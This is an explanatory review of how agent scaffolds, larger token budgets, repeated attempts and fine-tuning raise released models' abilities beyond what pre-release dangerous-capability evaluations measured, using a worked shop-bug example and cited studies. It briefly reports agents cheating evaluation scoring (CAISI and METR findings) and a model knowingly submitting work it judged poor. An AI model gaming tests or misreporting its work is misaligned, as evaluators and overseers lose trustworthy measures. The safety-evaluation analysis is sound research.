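# How outside agent frameworks and elicitation methods expand what released AI models can do, and when evaluations must be redone

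## How can a model become more capable after its release?

Companies that build advanced AI models test them before release for abilities that could help someone cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making biological weapons. The results help a company decide whether to release the model and with what protections. After release, other people use the model in ways the company did not try. They connect it to new tools, spend more money on each attempt, or write software that lets it work on a task for hours. If the company has published the model itself, other people can also train it further. Some of these changes let the model do things it failed to do in the company's tests.

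### The model and the system around it

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer uses to turn input text into output text. Training sets the weights. Developers usually train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and then deploy it, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026). Conversations with users don't change the frozen weights. When a chatbot recalls a user's name or reads an uploaded file, the software around the model has added that information to the input text.

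Most people use an AI model as part of a larger system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, classes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. The software that gives a model tools, memory, instructions and a loop to act in is called a scaffold, harness or agent framework. In a simple loop, the software sends the model a task, the model writes a command, and the software runs the command and adds the result to the model's next input. This repeats until the model submits an answer. A model working in this way is called an AI agent.

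Someone can therefore improve the system without changing the model's weights. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, does change the weights. Outsiders can also fine-tune a model if they have its weights or if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service.

### What developers test for, and what they decide

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could contribute to a particular kind of serious harm. Evaluators can't test the harm itself, so they use substitutes. *Declare and Justify* (2024) describes the procedure. Evaluators first work out how an AI system might cause the harm, then identify abilities that would appear before the dangerous one, design tasks that stand in for those precursor abilities, and try to get the model to do the tasks. If the model succeeds, the developer stops development or deployment until it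 has sufficient precautions in place. For computer crime, the substitute is often a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model must break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden string of text.

Many of these tests now involve agents. CAISI, the AI evaluation centre at the US standards institute NIST, says agent evaluations test whether models can use tools in a feedback loop to solve complex problems, such as debugging software or finding security flaws.

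Developers usually tie release decisions to evaluation scores through a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which they have promised stronger protections. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, examined twelve published company safety policies in 2025 and found thresholds in nine and conditions for halting deployment in nine. Developers release a model that stays below the threshold with ordinary protections, but one that reaches it may need better filters, tighter security for its weights or a restricted set of users.

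As *Declare and Justify* states, the procedure assumes that enough time and computation separate the precursor ability from the dangerous one for evaluators to notice the first and prevent the second. Improvements made after release can move a model part of the way toward the dangerous ability while nobody is testing.

### Why a test result is a lower bound

A score reflects the model, scaffold, tools, budget and number of attempts used in the test, and may change if any of them changes. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities is really a claim about a testing configuration if it omits how the testers elicited those capabilities. The paper's audit of academic studies suggests that readers often cannot tell which configuration was used. Only 21.2 percent of the full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether the testers had turned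 on reasoning mode.

The easiest condition to vary is the budget of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran up to twelve models on seven benchmarks at the UK AI Security Institute, with far larger budgets than testers usually allow. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark that testers already run with large budgets, nearly doubling the budget added 0.3 points. Their hacking exercises are more relevant to dangerous capabilities, and all ten models tested on them were still improving at the 50-million-token limit. A model that fails under a smaller limit may have failed only because it ran out of tokens.

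Allowing more attempts can also make a model more likely to succeed. If a model has a 10 percent chance of solving an exercise on each try, a tester who allows one try will usually record a failure. Ten independent tries give a 65 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and one success is enough for an attacker who can recognise the working answer.

Scaffolds can also hold a model back. In a 2024 experiment with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models, METR (2024) compared its own very simple agent with versions of two open-source ones, AutoGPT and an agent built on the LangChain toolkit. Both did noticeably worse than METR's agent when using the same model. A developer who tested with a poor scaffold would record the scaffold's faults as the model's limits. In its guidelines for evaluators, METR (2024) calls such failures "spurious", such as when the software cuts off the task instructions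 or the agent submits an answer without checking it despite having plenty of budget left. A little extra work removes these failures. "Real" failures, such as wrong reasoning about a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix, but METR also counts as real some problems that better tools might solve.

A developer measures the share of tasks a model solves under one configuration, but users can choose the best of all the configurations open to them. If the developer's configuration is among these, the measured score cannot exceed the best score users can reach, apart from chance variation, and it may be much lower. A model that fails a task in the developer's tests may therefore still be able to do it under other conditions. For this reason, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, advised treating measurements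 of dangerous capabilities as a lower bound. No developer can test every configuration open to users, and Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* notes that a developer probably cannot stand in for the entire machine-learning research community.

A model's success on a test proves an ability only if the model neither cheated nor saw the solutions in training. CAISI has found agents using their tools to cheat. Evaluators may also test a model in a setup that users don't have. They sometimes remove the model's trained refusals, or tell it whether each answer is correct. McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submissions on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, added 25 points when the model received such feedback and 9 when it did not. A user without an answer key gets the smaller gain, so a test that provides feedback can overstate what that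 user can do with the model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which AI systems often perform impressively in pre-deployment tests but worse in real conditions. This can be true of a model to which the lower-bound argument also applies, because the gap concerns typical performance in ordinary work, while the lower-bound argument concerns the best result a determined user can get. That best result is what matters when a single success could do the damage.

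### The elicitation gap

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do, by prompts, scaffolds, tools, more compute or further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between what an evaluation measured and what the best method available to users gets from the same model:

elicitation gap = max *P(c)* over *U* − *P(c*₀*)*

Suppose a developer tests its model on 100 hacking exercises, giving it a basic scaffold with a command line, 1 million tokens and one attempt at each exercise. The model solves 22. The company's policy requires stronger protections at 40, so the developer releases the model with ordinary ones. On the day of release, a skilled user with a budget of 10 million tokens could have used the model to solve 30. The gap between the developer's result and what a user could achieve is therefore already 8 percentage points, before anyone outside the company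 has invented new methods.

Eight months later, a security firm publishes a scaffold that adds a debugger, runs five attempts in parallel and checks each one. The model solves 47 with this scaffold. The gap is now 25 points and the model is above the threshold, though its weights haven't changed and the developer's report still lists 22. If the developer had originally tested with 10 million tokens, it would have measured 30, and the gap would have been zero at release and 17 points eight months later. Better testing before release shrinks the gap but doesn't remove the part that comes from methods invented later.

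### Two ways of sorting the improvements

Davidson and colleagues surveyed techniques that improve a model's performance after its main training and cost little compared with that training. They called these techniques post-training enhancements and sorted them into five kinds.

| Kind | What it does | Example | Added compute in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Lets the model work with outside software | WebGPT, a model that learned to use a web browser to answer factual questions and cite its sources | Fine-tuning at about 0.01% of training compute |
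| Prompting | Changes the input text | "Chain of thought": the prompt encourages the model to work through a problem step by step | About 10 times as much per answer |
| Scaffolding | Structures the model's reasoning and passes information between copies of it | LATS, an agent that explores a branching tree of candidate steps and reflects on each | About 80 times as much per answer |
| Solution selection | Produces many answers and picks one | A second model, trained as a judge, rates 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and submits the best | Fine-tuning at about 0.05% of training compute; 200 times as much per answer |
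| Data generation | Produces more or better examples for fine-tuning | A model writes programming puzzles and solutions, a program checks them, and the model trains on the correct ones | Fine-tuning at about 0.04% of training compute |

The kinds overlap, and Davidson and colleagues use "scaffolding" more narrowly than most engineers do now. A scaffold today normally includes tools, prompts and some way of choosing between answers. Developers have also built some of the listed methods into their models since the survey was published. Reasoning models, for example, are trained to produce chains of thought, so asking for one adds little.

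The figures in the cost column matter for safety because a great many organisations can afford to enhance a model that very few could afford to train. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the compute for training GPT-4 cost around $50 million. They found that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as a model's original training, and that most of the techniques improved performance on the relevant benchmark more than a fivefold increase in training compute would.

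Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) offer a newer classification that starts from the governance problem. In *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, they use the term "non-model gains" for improvements that come from neither the original training nor the standard refinement that follows it, and they distinguish three kinds.

*Inference gain* comes from using more computation while the model runs. Goemans and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). In their example, it beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

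*Systems gain* comes from building something around the model or from specialised fine-tuning. A leading example is Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind system that connects a language model to a code browser and a debugger. It is credited as the first language-model agent to discover a "zero-day", a security flaw unknown to the software's maker.

*Asset gain* comes from combining a model with something its developer does not have, such as a government's classified list of undisclosed software flaws. Goemans and colleagues give possible examples but no measured case, and they concede that secrecy makes the size of the gain very hard to estimate.

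Davidson and colleagues sort improvements by technique, while Goemans and colleagues sort them by whether the improver must supply computing power (inference gains), engineering (systems gains) or privileged access to classified assets. Choosing among 100 solutions is largely an inference gain. Most of the other techniques in the table are systems gains, and the table has no real place for classified assets. The newer scheme is more useful for judging what a test before release could have covered, because a developer can buy computation and imitate good engineering but cannot test its model with secret material it has never seen.

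Goemans and colleagues argue from these gains that rules should cover more than the model itself. They address the objection that the underlying model still limits what any scaffold can achieve, and that the striking demonstrations have mostly used the strongest models of their day. They accept that the model still matters, but answer that cheap improvements let more people reach a dangerous level of ability, even where the highest attainable level stays the same. They also say that most systems built on leading models do not meaningfully advance the frontier, so their concern is with a minority of systems.

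### Who makes the changes, and how they spread

Many different groups improve released models. Academic researchers publish prompting methods and agent designs. Start-ups sell agents. BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety courses, cites Devin, a system for automating software engineering, and AutoGPT, which put a scaffold around GPT-4. Hobbyists adapt open-source agents like AutoGPT for their own purposes. Security firms and research teams have built systems that search for vulnerabilities. Criminals can use the same tools, and states can add their own engineers and secret data. In the autumn of 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built an elaborate scaffold on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Goemans and colleagues cite this as a case of misuse through systems gain.

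A scaffold is program code and written instructions, so people can easily copy it and often adapt it to a different model with modest changes. Guarding its model's weights gives a company no control over a method someone else has posted online. A competent programmer may even be able to rebuild a scaffold from a description. The user still needs access to a model, money to run it, and sometimes considerable skill. A published scaffold is also not necessarily a good one. METR put real effort into building more elaborate agents, but they brought no statistically significant gain over its simple one.

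Developers also improve released models by fine-tuning new versions, adding tools to their products and connecting those products to new sources of information. In METR's experiment, OpenAI's refinement of GPT-4 had a far larger effect than anything METR added afterwards. For safety, these updates differ from outside improvements because the developer knows about them in advance. It chooses the release date and can evaluate the new version before users get it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes an arrangement in which an evaluation stays valid until the next discrete update, when evaluators test again.

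When outsiders improve what a released model can do, no new release marks the change. The model keeps its name and version number, and nobody has to notify the developer. The old evaluation still describes the weights accurately, but it becomes a worse guide to what people can do with them. Developers can also change the system around an existing model, for example by adding a browser or allowing longer working sessions. The company controls these changes, but a rule that requires testing only when the weights change would miss them.

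## How does a scaffold get more out of the same model?

A scaffold controls the text the model receives at each step, the commands it can run and what happens to its output. How well the model does a task depends heavily on all three. Suppose an online shop's program sometimes charges sales tax twice, and someone asks a model to fix the fault in a codebase of several hundred files. The shop has a test suite, a set of small programs that check whether the code works as it should.

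### The plain loop

A model without tools could only guess at the cause, but an agent using ReAct, now a standard simple design, can investigate. The model writes a sentence or two of reasoning, such as "The checkout page probably adds the tax," and then a command to search the files for the word "tax". The scaffold runs the command and puts the output into the model's input. The model reads it, reasons again and opens one of the files. It continues until it has changed the code, run the tests and submitted its answer. Wolfe's *Agent Evaluation* explains that the software pauses the model's writing after each tool request and resumes it once the result is in.

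Earlier agents could already act and read the results. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) added reasoning. At step *t*, an agent picks an action from a set *A*, given its context *c*ₜ, the record of what it has done and seen. ReAct widens the choice to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. A thought from *L* is added to the context, so that *c*ₜ₊₁ = (*c*ₜ, thought), but changes nothing in the outside world. The model can then use the thought when choosing its next action.

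Adding thoughts to an agent that searched Wikipedia using Google's PaLM-540B raised its accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions, from 25.7 to 27.4 percent. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, ReAct beat specially trained systems by 34 points after seeing only one or two worked examples. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation, attributing the performance to the close similarity between the worked examples and the tasks. It reports that small changes to the examples, such as synonyms, could hurt performance. This objection concerns the written reasoning, and the shop's agent would still need to see what its commands did.

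The plain loop fails in recognisable ways. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, 2025) sorted failed runs by cause. Repeating an action that had already failed caused 12 of 31 failures by a GPT-4 agent, but only 2 of 32 by o1, an early reasoning model. Another 16 of o1's failures came from abandoning the task too soon, often by submitting unchecked work. Poor planning or choice of tools caused 4 of the GPT-4 failures and 6 of o1's.

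### What each component repairs

The shop's agent may first need better tools. With only a basic command line, it might open a file by printing all 5,000 lines and change one line by rewriting the whole file. A viewer that shows selected lines and an editor that rejects broken syntax prevent many mistakes. Tools also limit what the agent can find out. *Before Agents Decide* (2026) points out that an agent with only search and retrieval cannot set up a comparison that would tell two explanations apart. With a debugger, the shop's agent can process one order with a discount code and one without, and see that the tax doubles only with the code.

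Every file and test result adds to the input, and a model can read only a limited amount at once, called its context window. After sixty steps, the record of the first faulty order may no longer fit. The crudest remedy is to drop the oldest material, as Starace (2026) did in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* when tool output overran the window in a set of general-assistant tasks. The agent can then keep working, but it may repeat a search whose record was dropped. Other scaffolds have the model summarise its history, which engineers call compaction, or save important facts to a file. A summary may leave out a detail that matters later. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a simple scaffold with automatic compaction seemed to do worse than METR's usual scaffold, though METR had refined the simple one far less.

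Suppose the agent now finds a line that adds tax, deletes it and submits, although a second file contains the same fault. A written plan lists the remaining steps: reproduce the fault, find every place that adds tax, correct them all and rerun the tests. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) measured the effect of plans on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults. They ran Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, inside Claude Code. It fixed 42.8 percent of the faults without a plan, 48.2 percent when it first wrote its own and 57.8 percent when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the plan. They attribute the gain solely to the quality of the plan. But the planner could spend up to 500 turns exploring the code before the 100 turns of repair began, so some of the gain may come from the extra reading. The best result also relied on a stronger model for the planning.

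A critic is an extra model call that checks the work before the agent submits it. It addresses o1's tendency to stop early. In the shop's case, the critic would detect that the agent never reran the tests and return the work to it. A critic with the same weights as the agent may make the same mistake, so a test result is better evidence than the critic's judgment.

Finding every use of a program's tax function might mean reading two hundred files, most of whose text would be useless afterwards. The main agent can hand the search to a subagent, a separate run of a model with its own context, and receive only a list of six locations. METR describes Claude Code as a simple loop whose main agent can start subagents to search code or plan the next steps. A subagent starts with only the information the main agent gives it, so a vague request can produce a confident wrong answer.

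Stored skills save an agent from solving the same problem on every task. After working out that the shop's tests need a particular database running, an agent can write instructions for the next one. People write such documents too. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues list them among the components of current scaffolds, along with tools, memory and calls to other models. They compared scaffolds on a public leaderboard and found large effects, but the data were too coarse to separate the components' contributions. Except for plans, the components described here are supported more by the failures they target than by measured gains.

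### Triframe

METR's Triframe combines several of these ideas at every step. METR originally developed it for o1-preview, when OpenAI's first reasoning models seemed to struggle with using tools and responding to feedback from their environment.

In the procedure Kwa and colleagues describe, an adviser first writes a plan for the next move. Actors then propose six commands, three that follow the plan and three that ignore it. Raters give each command two scores between −2 and 2, and the scaffold runs the command with the highest average. The adviser, actors and raters are all calls to the same model with different instructions.

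In the shop's case, the adviser might suggest editing the checkout file. One actor proposes the edit, another proposes rerunning the failing test with more detailed logging, and a third proposes repeating a search that has already found nothing. If the raters give the edit 1 and 0, the test 2 and 1, and the search −2 and −1, the scaffold runs the test. Proposals that don't follow the adviser's plan give some protection if the plan is bad, and the raters can block a pointless repetition. But they judge commands before the scaffold runs them, so they can't catch a mistake that only the output would reveal.

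All this takes many more tokens per action than a plain loop. Starace tested a different three-part design. After an actor works on part of the task, a rater reviews the progress and either asks for a revision or declares the task complete. On the harder tasks, Starace's structured scaffolds made fewer tool calls than ReAct but recovered from mistakes more often.

### Catching errors on a long task

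Suppose the repair takes ten steps, each step succeeds with probability 0.9, and one failed step ruins the result. The agent completes the repair with probability

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

Now add a checker that notices 80 percent of failed steps and allows one retry. A step succeeds if the first try works, or if the first try fails, the checker notices and the second try works:

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.972

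The whole repair now succeeds with probability 0.972¹⁰ ≈ 0.75. Raising the success rate of each step by about 7 percentage points has raised that of the whole repair by 40 points.

This calculation assumes that steps fail independently, that a retry is as likely to work as a first try, and that the checker never rejects good work. The second assumption is the most doubtful, because a model that has misread the tax rules will probably misread them again. If a retry works only 30 percent of the time, each step succeeds 92.4 percent of the time and the whole repair 45 percent. False alarms lower the success rate less. If retries work 90 percent of the time, as before, but the checker also rejects a tenth of the correct steps, the whole repair still succeeds 69 percent of the time.

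The first figure can be too low if steps tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose half of all repairs are so familiar that every step works, and steps in the other half succeed 80 percent of the time. The average step still succeeds 90 percent of the time, but an agent without a checker now completes 55 percent of the repairs.

METR's measurements suggest that real tasks do differ like this. Its time horizon is the length of task, timed on skilled people, that an agent completes at a chosen success rate. If an agent had a constant chance of failure per minute, the idea behind *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), its horizon at 80 percent success would be about a third as long as its horizon at 50 percent (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32). Kwa and colleagues found that it was only a quarter to a sixth as long. One would expect such a wide gap if tasks of the same length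 vary a good deal in difficulty.

### Many attempts at one task

A scaffold can also start the whole task again. If a model solves a task 5 percent of the time, the chance that it succeeds at least once in 50 independent tries is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

This helps only if there is a way to identify the right answer. Someone who picks one of the 50 answers at random still has a 5 percent chance of being right. Taking the most common answer works when the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one, but the gains can be modest. Yao and colleagues had PaLM-540B reason through each HotpotQA question 21 times and took the majority answer, which raised accuracy from 29.4 to 33.4 percent.

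Even a fairly good checker can accept a wrong answer. Suppose 5 percent of a model's attempts are correct, and the checker accepts all of those plus 10 percent of the wrong ones. Wrong answers that pass the check then make up 9.5 percent of all attempts, so the first answer the checker accepts is right only about 34 percent of the time.

The figure of 92 percent also depends on the attempts being independent. A model could average 5 percent by always solving one task in twenty and never solving the others, in which case 50 tries are no better than one. Or it could solve one task in ten about half the time and never solve the rest, and then 50 tries would bring the total to about 10 percent. Real models fall somewhere between these cases and full independence. Starace made three attempts at each question and grouped them in the statistical analysis because they were not independent.

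Choosing the best attempt after seeing the scores can make a system look much stronger than it is. METR calculated that an imaginary composite agent, which matched the best agent METR had tested on each task, would have a time horizon of about 10 hours, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR warned that the composite benefits from whichever agent was luckiest on each task, and doubted that anyone could build a real agent nearly as good with only one attempt per task.

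Repeated attempts help most with code, exploits and some mathematics, because a program can easily check the answers. The shop can run its tests on 50 proposed repairs and discard those that fail. An attacker can try 50 exploits on a private copy of the target software and see which one gives access. Proof-checking software can verify a mathematical proof written in a formal language. A program can't check a business strategy this way, and the only reliable test of a laboratory method may be to carry it out, which takes time and materials.

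Kwa and colleagues note that realistic tasks rarely have automatic scoring, and that very few of their own test tasks punish a single mistake. An attacker's failed attempts on a live network might alert the defenders, so success on a private copy doesn't guarantee success on the real one. Automatic checks can also accept bad work. METR corrects for agents that cheat its scoring. Counting the cheats as successes would have raised the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to 3 hours 50 minutes.

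### Scaffolds designed by search

People wrote most of the scaffolds described so far, but models can write them too. One of METR's research-engineering tasks asks an agent to build a scaffold around GPT-3.5 that solves as many programming-contest problems as possible. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, turned the same idea into an automated search. Their system starts from a coding agent with a command line and a simple file editor, and keeps an archive of every working version it produces. Each round has five steps:

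1. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants.
2. A model reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes a general improvement to the agent's code.
3. The parent receives the proposal as a programming task and edits a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on a few benchmark tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores below its parent.

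The last step matters because a change that lowers the score now may make a later improvement possible. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of its SWE-bench tasks, up from 20 percent at the start. On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, a similar search raised the score from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The search left the model's weights unchanged and modified the code around them, adding finer control over viewing and editing files and a step that generates several repairs and chooses among them. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

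The search started from a very plain agent, so the gain overstates what it would add to a good scaffold. The SWE-bench search used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Starace cites a score of 62.2 percent for that model on SWE-bench Verified with strong elicitation. The two test sets may differ, but the search had probably not produced a better scaffold than the best human designers had. Zhang and colleagues report that its scaffold also improved the scores of other models, so other people could reuse it.

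The method needs a score that a computer can calculate hundreds of times, so it suits the same tasks as repeated attempts. A small company could afford to use it at this price. Gundlach and colleagues expect companies to use more computation to improve scaffolds, but are unsure how much scaffolds can still improve.

### When a scaffold makes a model worse

Instructions that suit one use can be harmful in another. When METR ran GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the model sometimes ended a task by offering to do more work, although no user was present to reply. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.5 once completed a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor and submitted it anyway. METR suspects that ticking off the steps made the model less likely to reopen them. In preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so a design that suits one model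 can work less well for another.

Training can also tie a model to a particular scaffold. Many developers of open coding models fine-tune them on records of successful runs, and most public collections of these records come from one scaffold, OpenHands. Thangarajah and colleagues compared the SWE-bench Verified scores of four fine-tuned models and their two base models in four scaffolds. Two of the fine-tuned models, SWE-Lego and Nebius, were trained on OpenHands records, and the other two were trained differently. The table gives the percentage of faults each model fixed.

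| Model | OpenHands | mini-swe-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (base) | 29.0 | 8.0 | 18.4 | 23.2 |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | 52.6 | 37.6 | 8.4 | 44.2 |
| SERA-32B | 54.2 | 26.4 | 35.8 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 | 50.5 | 15.6 | 26.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (base) | 25.2 | 14.0 | 27.6 | 26.8 |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | 49.7 | 20.4 | 35.8 | 46.0 |

Some of the losses have simple technical causes. SWE-Lego's score collapsed in OpenCode because the scaffold could not read the model's tool-request format, so most runs contained no usable action. SERA and Nex-N1 at first failed completely in Claude Code, which assumed a longer context than they had trained with. Thangarajah and colleagues suspect that planning habits explain much of the rest. To test this, they fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder on 576 successful Claude Code runs that included written plans. Working from its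 own plan, the fine-tuned model beat the original model without a plan by 13 points in Claude Code, but by only 7 in mini-swe-agent and 3.4 in OpenCode.

Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning causes the differences between scaffolds, because the base models' scores vary by fewer points. The table supports a weaker claim, since Qwen3-32B, which had no such training, loses almost three-quarters of its score between OpenHands and mini-swe-agent, a larger proportional loss than that of SERA or Nebius. The researchers also used published OpenHands scores for the fine-tuned models but ran the other three scaffolds themselves, so test conditions may account for part of the drop. Outside OpenHands, the fine-tuned models still beat their base models in 11 of 12 comparisons.

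Gundlach and colleagues speculate that developers of closed models could gain an advantage by training a model inside their own scaffold while adjusting the scaffold to suit the model, which would make it harder for outsiders to improve on the developer's system. An evaluator who chooses the wrong scaffold for an open model can miss most of what the model can do. Someone who tested SWE-Lego only in OpenCode would have reported a score of 8.4 percent, but could have expected about 52.6 percent in OpenHands.

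## How large are the gains, and do they shrink as models improve?

### Measurements from 2023 to 2025

Percentage points on different benchmarks are hard to compare, because ten points may be easy to gain on one and very hard on another. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to bring the same improvement as an enhancement. Suppose a model trained with compute *C* reaches a certain score with the enhancement, and a model without it would need compute *C′* to reach the same score. Then

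compute-equivalent gain = *C′* / *C*

Davidson and colleagues searched other researchers' papers, rather than running experiments, for cases in which a small enhanced model beat a larger plain one. In one case, a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with a verifier, the trained judge that picks the best of 100 solutions, beat a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter version without one. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the verifier's gain was equivalent to more than a 26-fold increase in training compute. By the same reasoning, the gain was more than 13-fold for teaching a model to use a web browser, more than 9-fold for chain of thought on many benchmarks, and more than 10-fold for LATS, the agent that explores a tree of candidate steps. The LATS figure relies on rough estimates of the compute used to train GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because the true amounts are not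 public.

Where the papers offered no suitable pair of models, Davidson and colleagues extrapolated from a trend. In one study, training a verifier to check every step of a solution, and not only the final answer, raised accuracy by 8 points. In the same study, using 200 times as much training compute raised it by 20 points. If every multiplication of compute by the same factor adds the same number of points, the compute-equivalent gain is

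200^(8/20) ≈ 8

The estimate depends heavily on how much extra compute raises the score. If 200 times the compute had added only 10 points, the same 8-point improvement would have counted as a gain of about 69-fold. A very high estimate can therefore mean that extra training does little on that benchmark. For one combination of fine-tuning and majority voting, the estimated gain on a set of mathematics problems was 1.2 million-fold. Davidson and colleagues call some of their estimates implausibly high.

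Davidson and colleagues list other weaknesses in their estimates. The large model in their chain-of-thought comparison had been trained on too little data for its size, which made the gain look bigger than it was. Researchers who invent a technique tend to publish the benchmarks that make it look good. The unit also makes no sense for tasks that no model could do without the enhancement, such as running code. The gains from several techniques can't simply be multiplied, because they probably overlap. Davidson and colleagues trust the estimates as a group more than any single one. They did not find that gains shrink with scale. Chain of thought helped larger models more, and many of the techniques worked only once a model was large enough.

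OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that on SWE-bench Lite, an easier selection of real software faults, GPT-4 solved 2.7 percent with an early scaffold and 28.3 percent with one called CodeR. The early scaffold retrieved files that seemed relevant and put them in the model's input, so the tenfold difference comes partly from a very weak starting point. A flawed benchmark can also hide a model's ability. With the same scaffold, GPT-4o's score rose from 16 percent on the original SWE-bench to 33.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified, from which OpenAI had removed tasks with vague descriptions or unfair tests.

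Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) started from a more reasonable baseline in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. Their scaffold gave each model a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor, with limits of 50 messages and 2 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of SWE-bench Verified with this scaffold, while the best public scaffold known to use the same model solved 62.2 percent. They explain that the top scaffolds usually use more computation and build in knowledge of the benchmark, for instance with separate prompts for finding the fault and writing tests. They called their own setup "low elicitation" and the best public results "high elicitation".

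They expected the gap to persist in January 2026, with forecasts of 54 percent and 87 percent. They forecast a smaller gap on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, with scores of 55 percent and 66 percent, probably because few people had yet tried to get high scores on it. A small gap on a public leaderboard may therefore only mean that few people have worked on the problem.

### Three scaffolds on general tasks

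Starace tested in 2026 whether the gap shrinks, and before collecting any data registered the prediction that the most capable models would depend least on the choice of scaffold. The test used 139 questions from GAIA, which call for web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Five models attempted each question three times in each of three scaffolds. The first was the plain ReAct loop. The second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan without using any tools, and a fresh run then carried it out.

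The table shows the difference between each model's accuracy in its best and worst scaffolds, in percentage points. It excludes runs affected by a software fault.

| Model | 53 easier questions | 86 harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

On the easier questions, the gain over ReAct fell steadily from Haiku, the weakest of the three Claude models, to Opus, the strongest. Opus could already answer most of them in ReAct, which left little room for improvement. On the harder questions, however, Opus had the largest gain in the experiment, from 56 percent in ReAct to 84 percent in the scaffold with a planner, actor and rater. That scaffold clearly beat ReAct on the harder questions for all three Claude models, but not for Gemini or GPT-5.5. Stronger models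 don't consistently gain more either, since GPT-5.5 is also a leading model and its score hardly changed.

The 28-point difference is uncertain, partly because ReAct had different tools from the other two scaffolds. ReAct used a web browser that it had to operate page by page, while the others had a search tool and a text editor. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of the tools and the scaffold design. On the harder questions, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, against 8.8 and 6.4 for the others, and some of the extra calls may have been steps in the browser.

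The software fault is a bigger problem. Anthropic's servers sometimes returned an error code that its client software could not read, which ended the run. This happened mostly in the two more elaborate scaffolds. If the lost runs count as failures, the gap for Opus on the harder questions falls from 28 to 14 points. Leaving them out is fairer only if they would have succeeded as often as the rest. The fault arose when a model fetched web pages, so the lost runs may have involved harder questions than average, and the true gap probably lies between the two figures.

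Starace also turned off the models' reasoning modes to control the cost. A scaffold that makes the model write a plan may help most when the model has not already produced a long chain of reasoning, so the gaps might be smaller with reasoning turned on, which is how most people would use these models for hard questions.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Gundlach and colleagues found large effects in a broader but less controlled dataset, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which reports the accuracy and cost of agents on benchmarks that range from programming to web browsing. The leaderboard usually runs a model both in a general scaffold and in one built for the benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues asked how much of the variation in results for 18 models came from the model and how much from the scaffold.

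Gundlach and colleagues first predicted each score from the benchmark and the cost of the run, which accounted for about 52 percent of the variation. Adding which scaffold was used improved the prediction more than adding which model was used. In the most extreme cases, changing the scaffold gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost, which they compare to roughly two years of falling prices for AI computation.

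The effects of scaffolds differed between benchmarks. On ScienceAgentBench, a scaffold that lets the model debug its own code made models cheaper to run and more accurate. On GAIA, switching from the general scaffold to a specialised research agent helped some models and hurt others, so the ranking of models depended on the scaffold.

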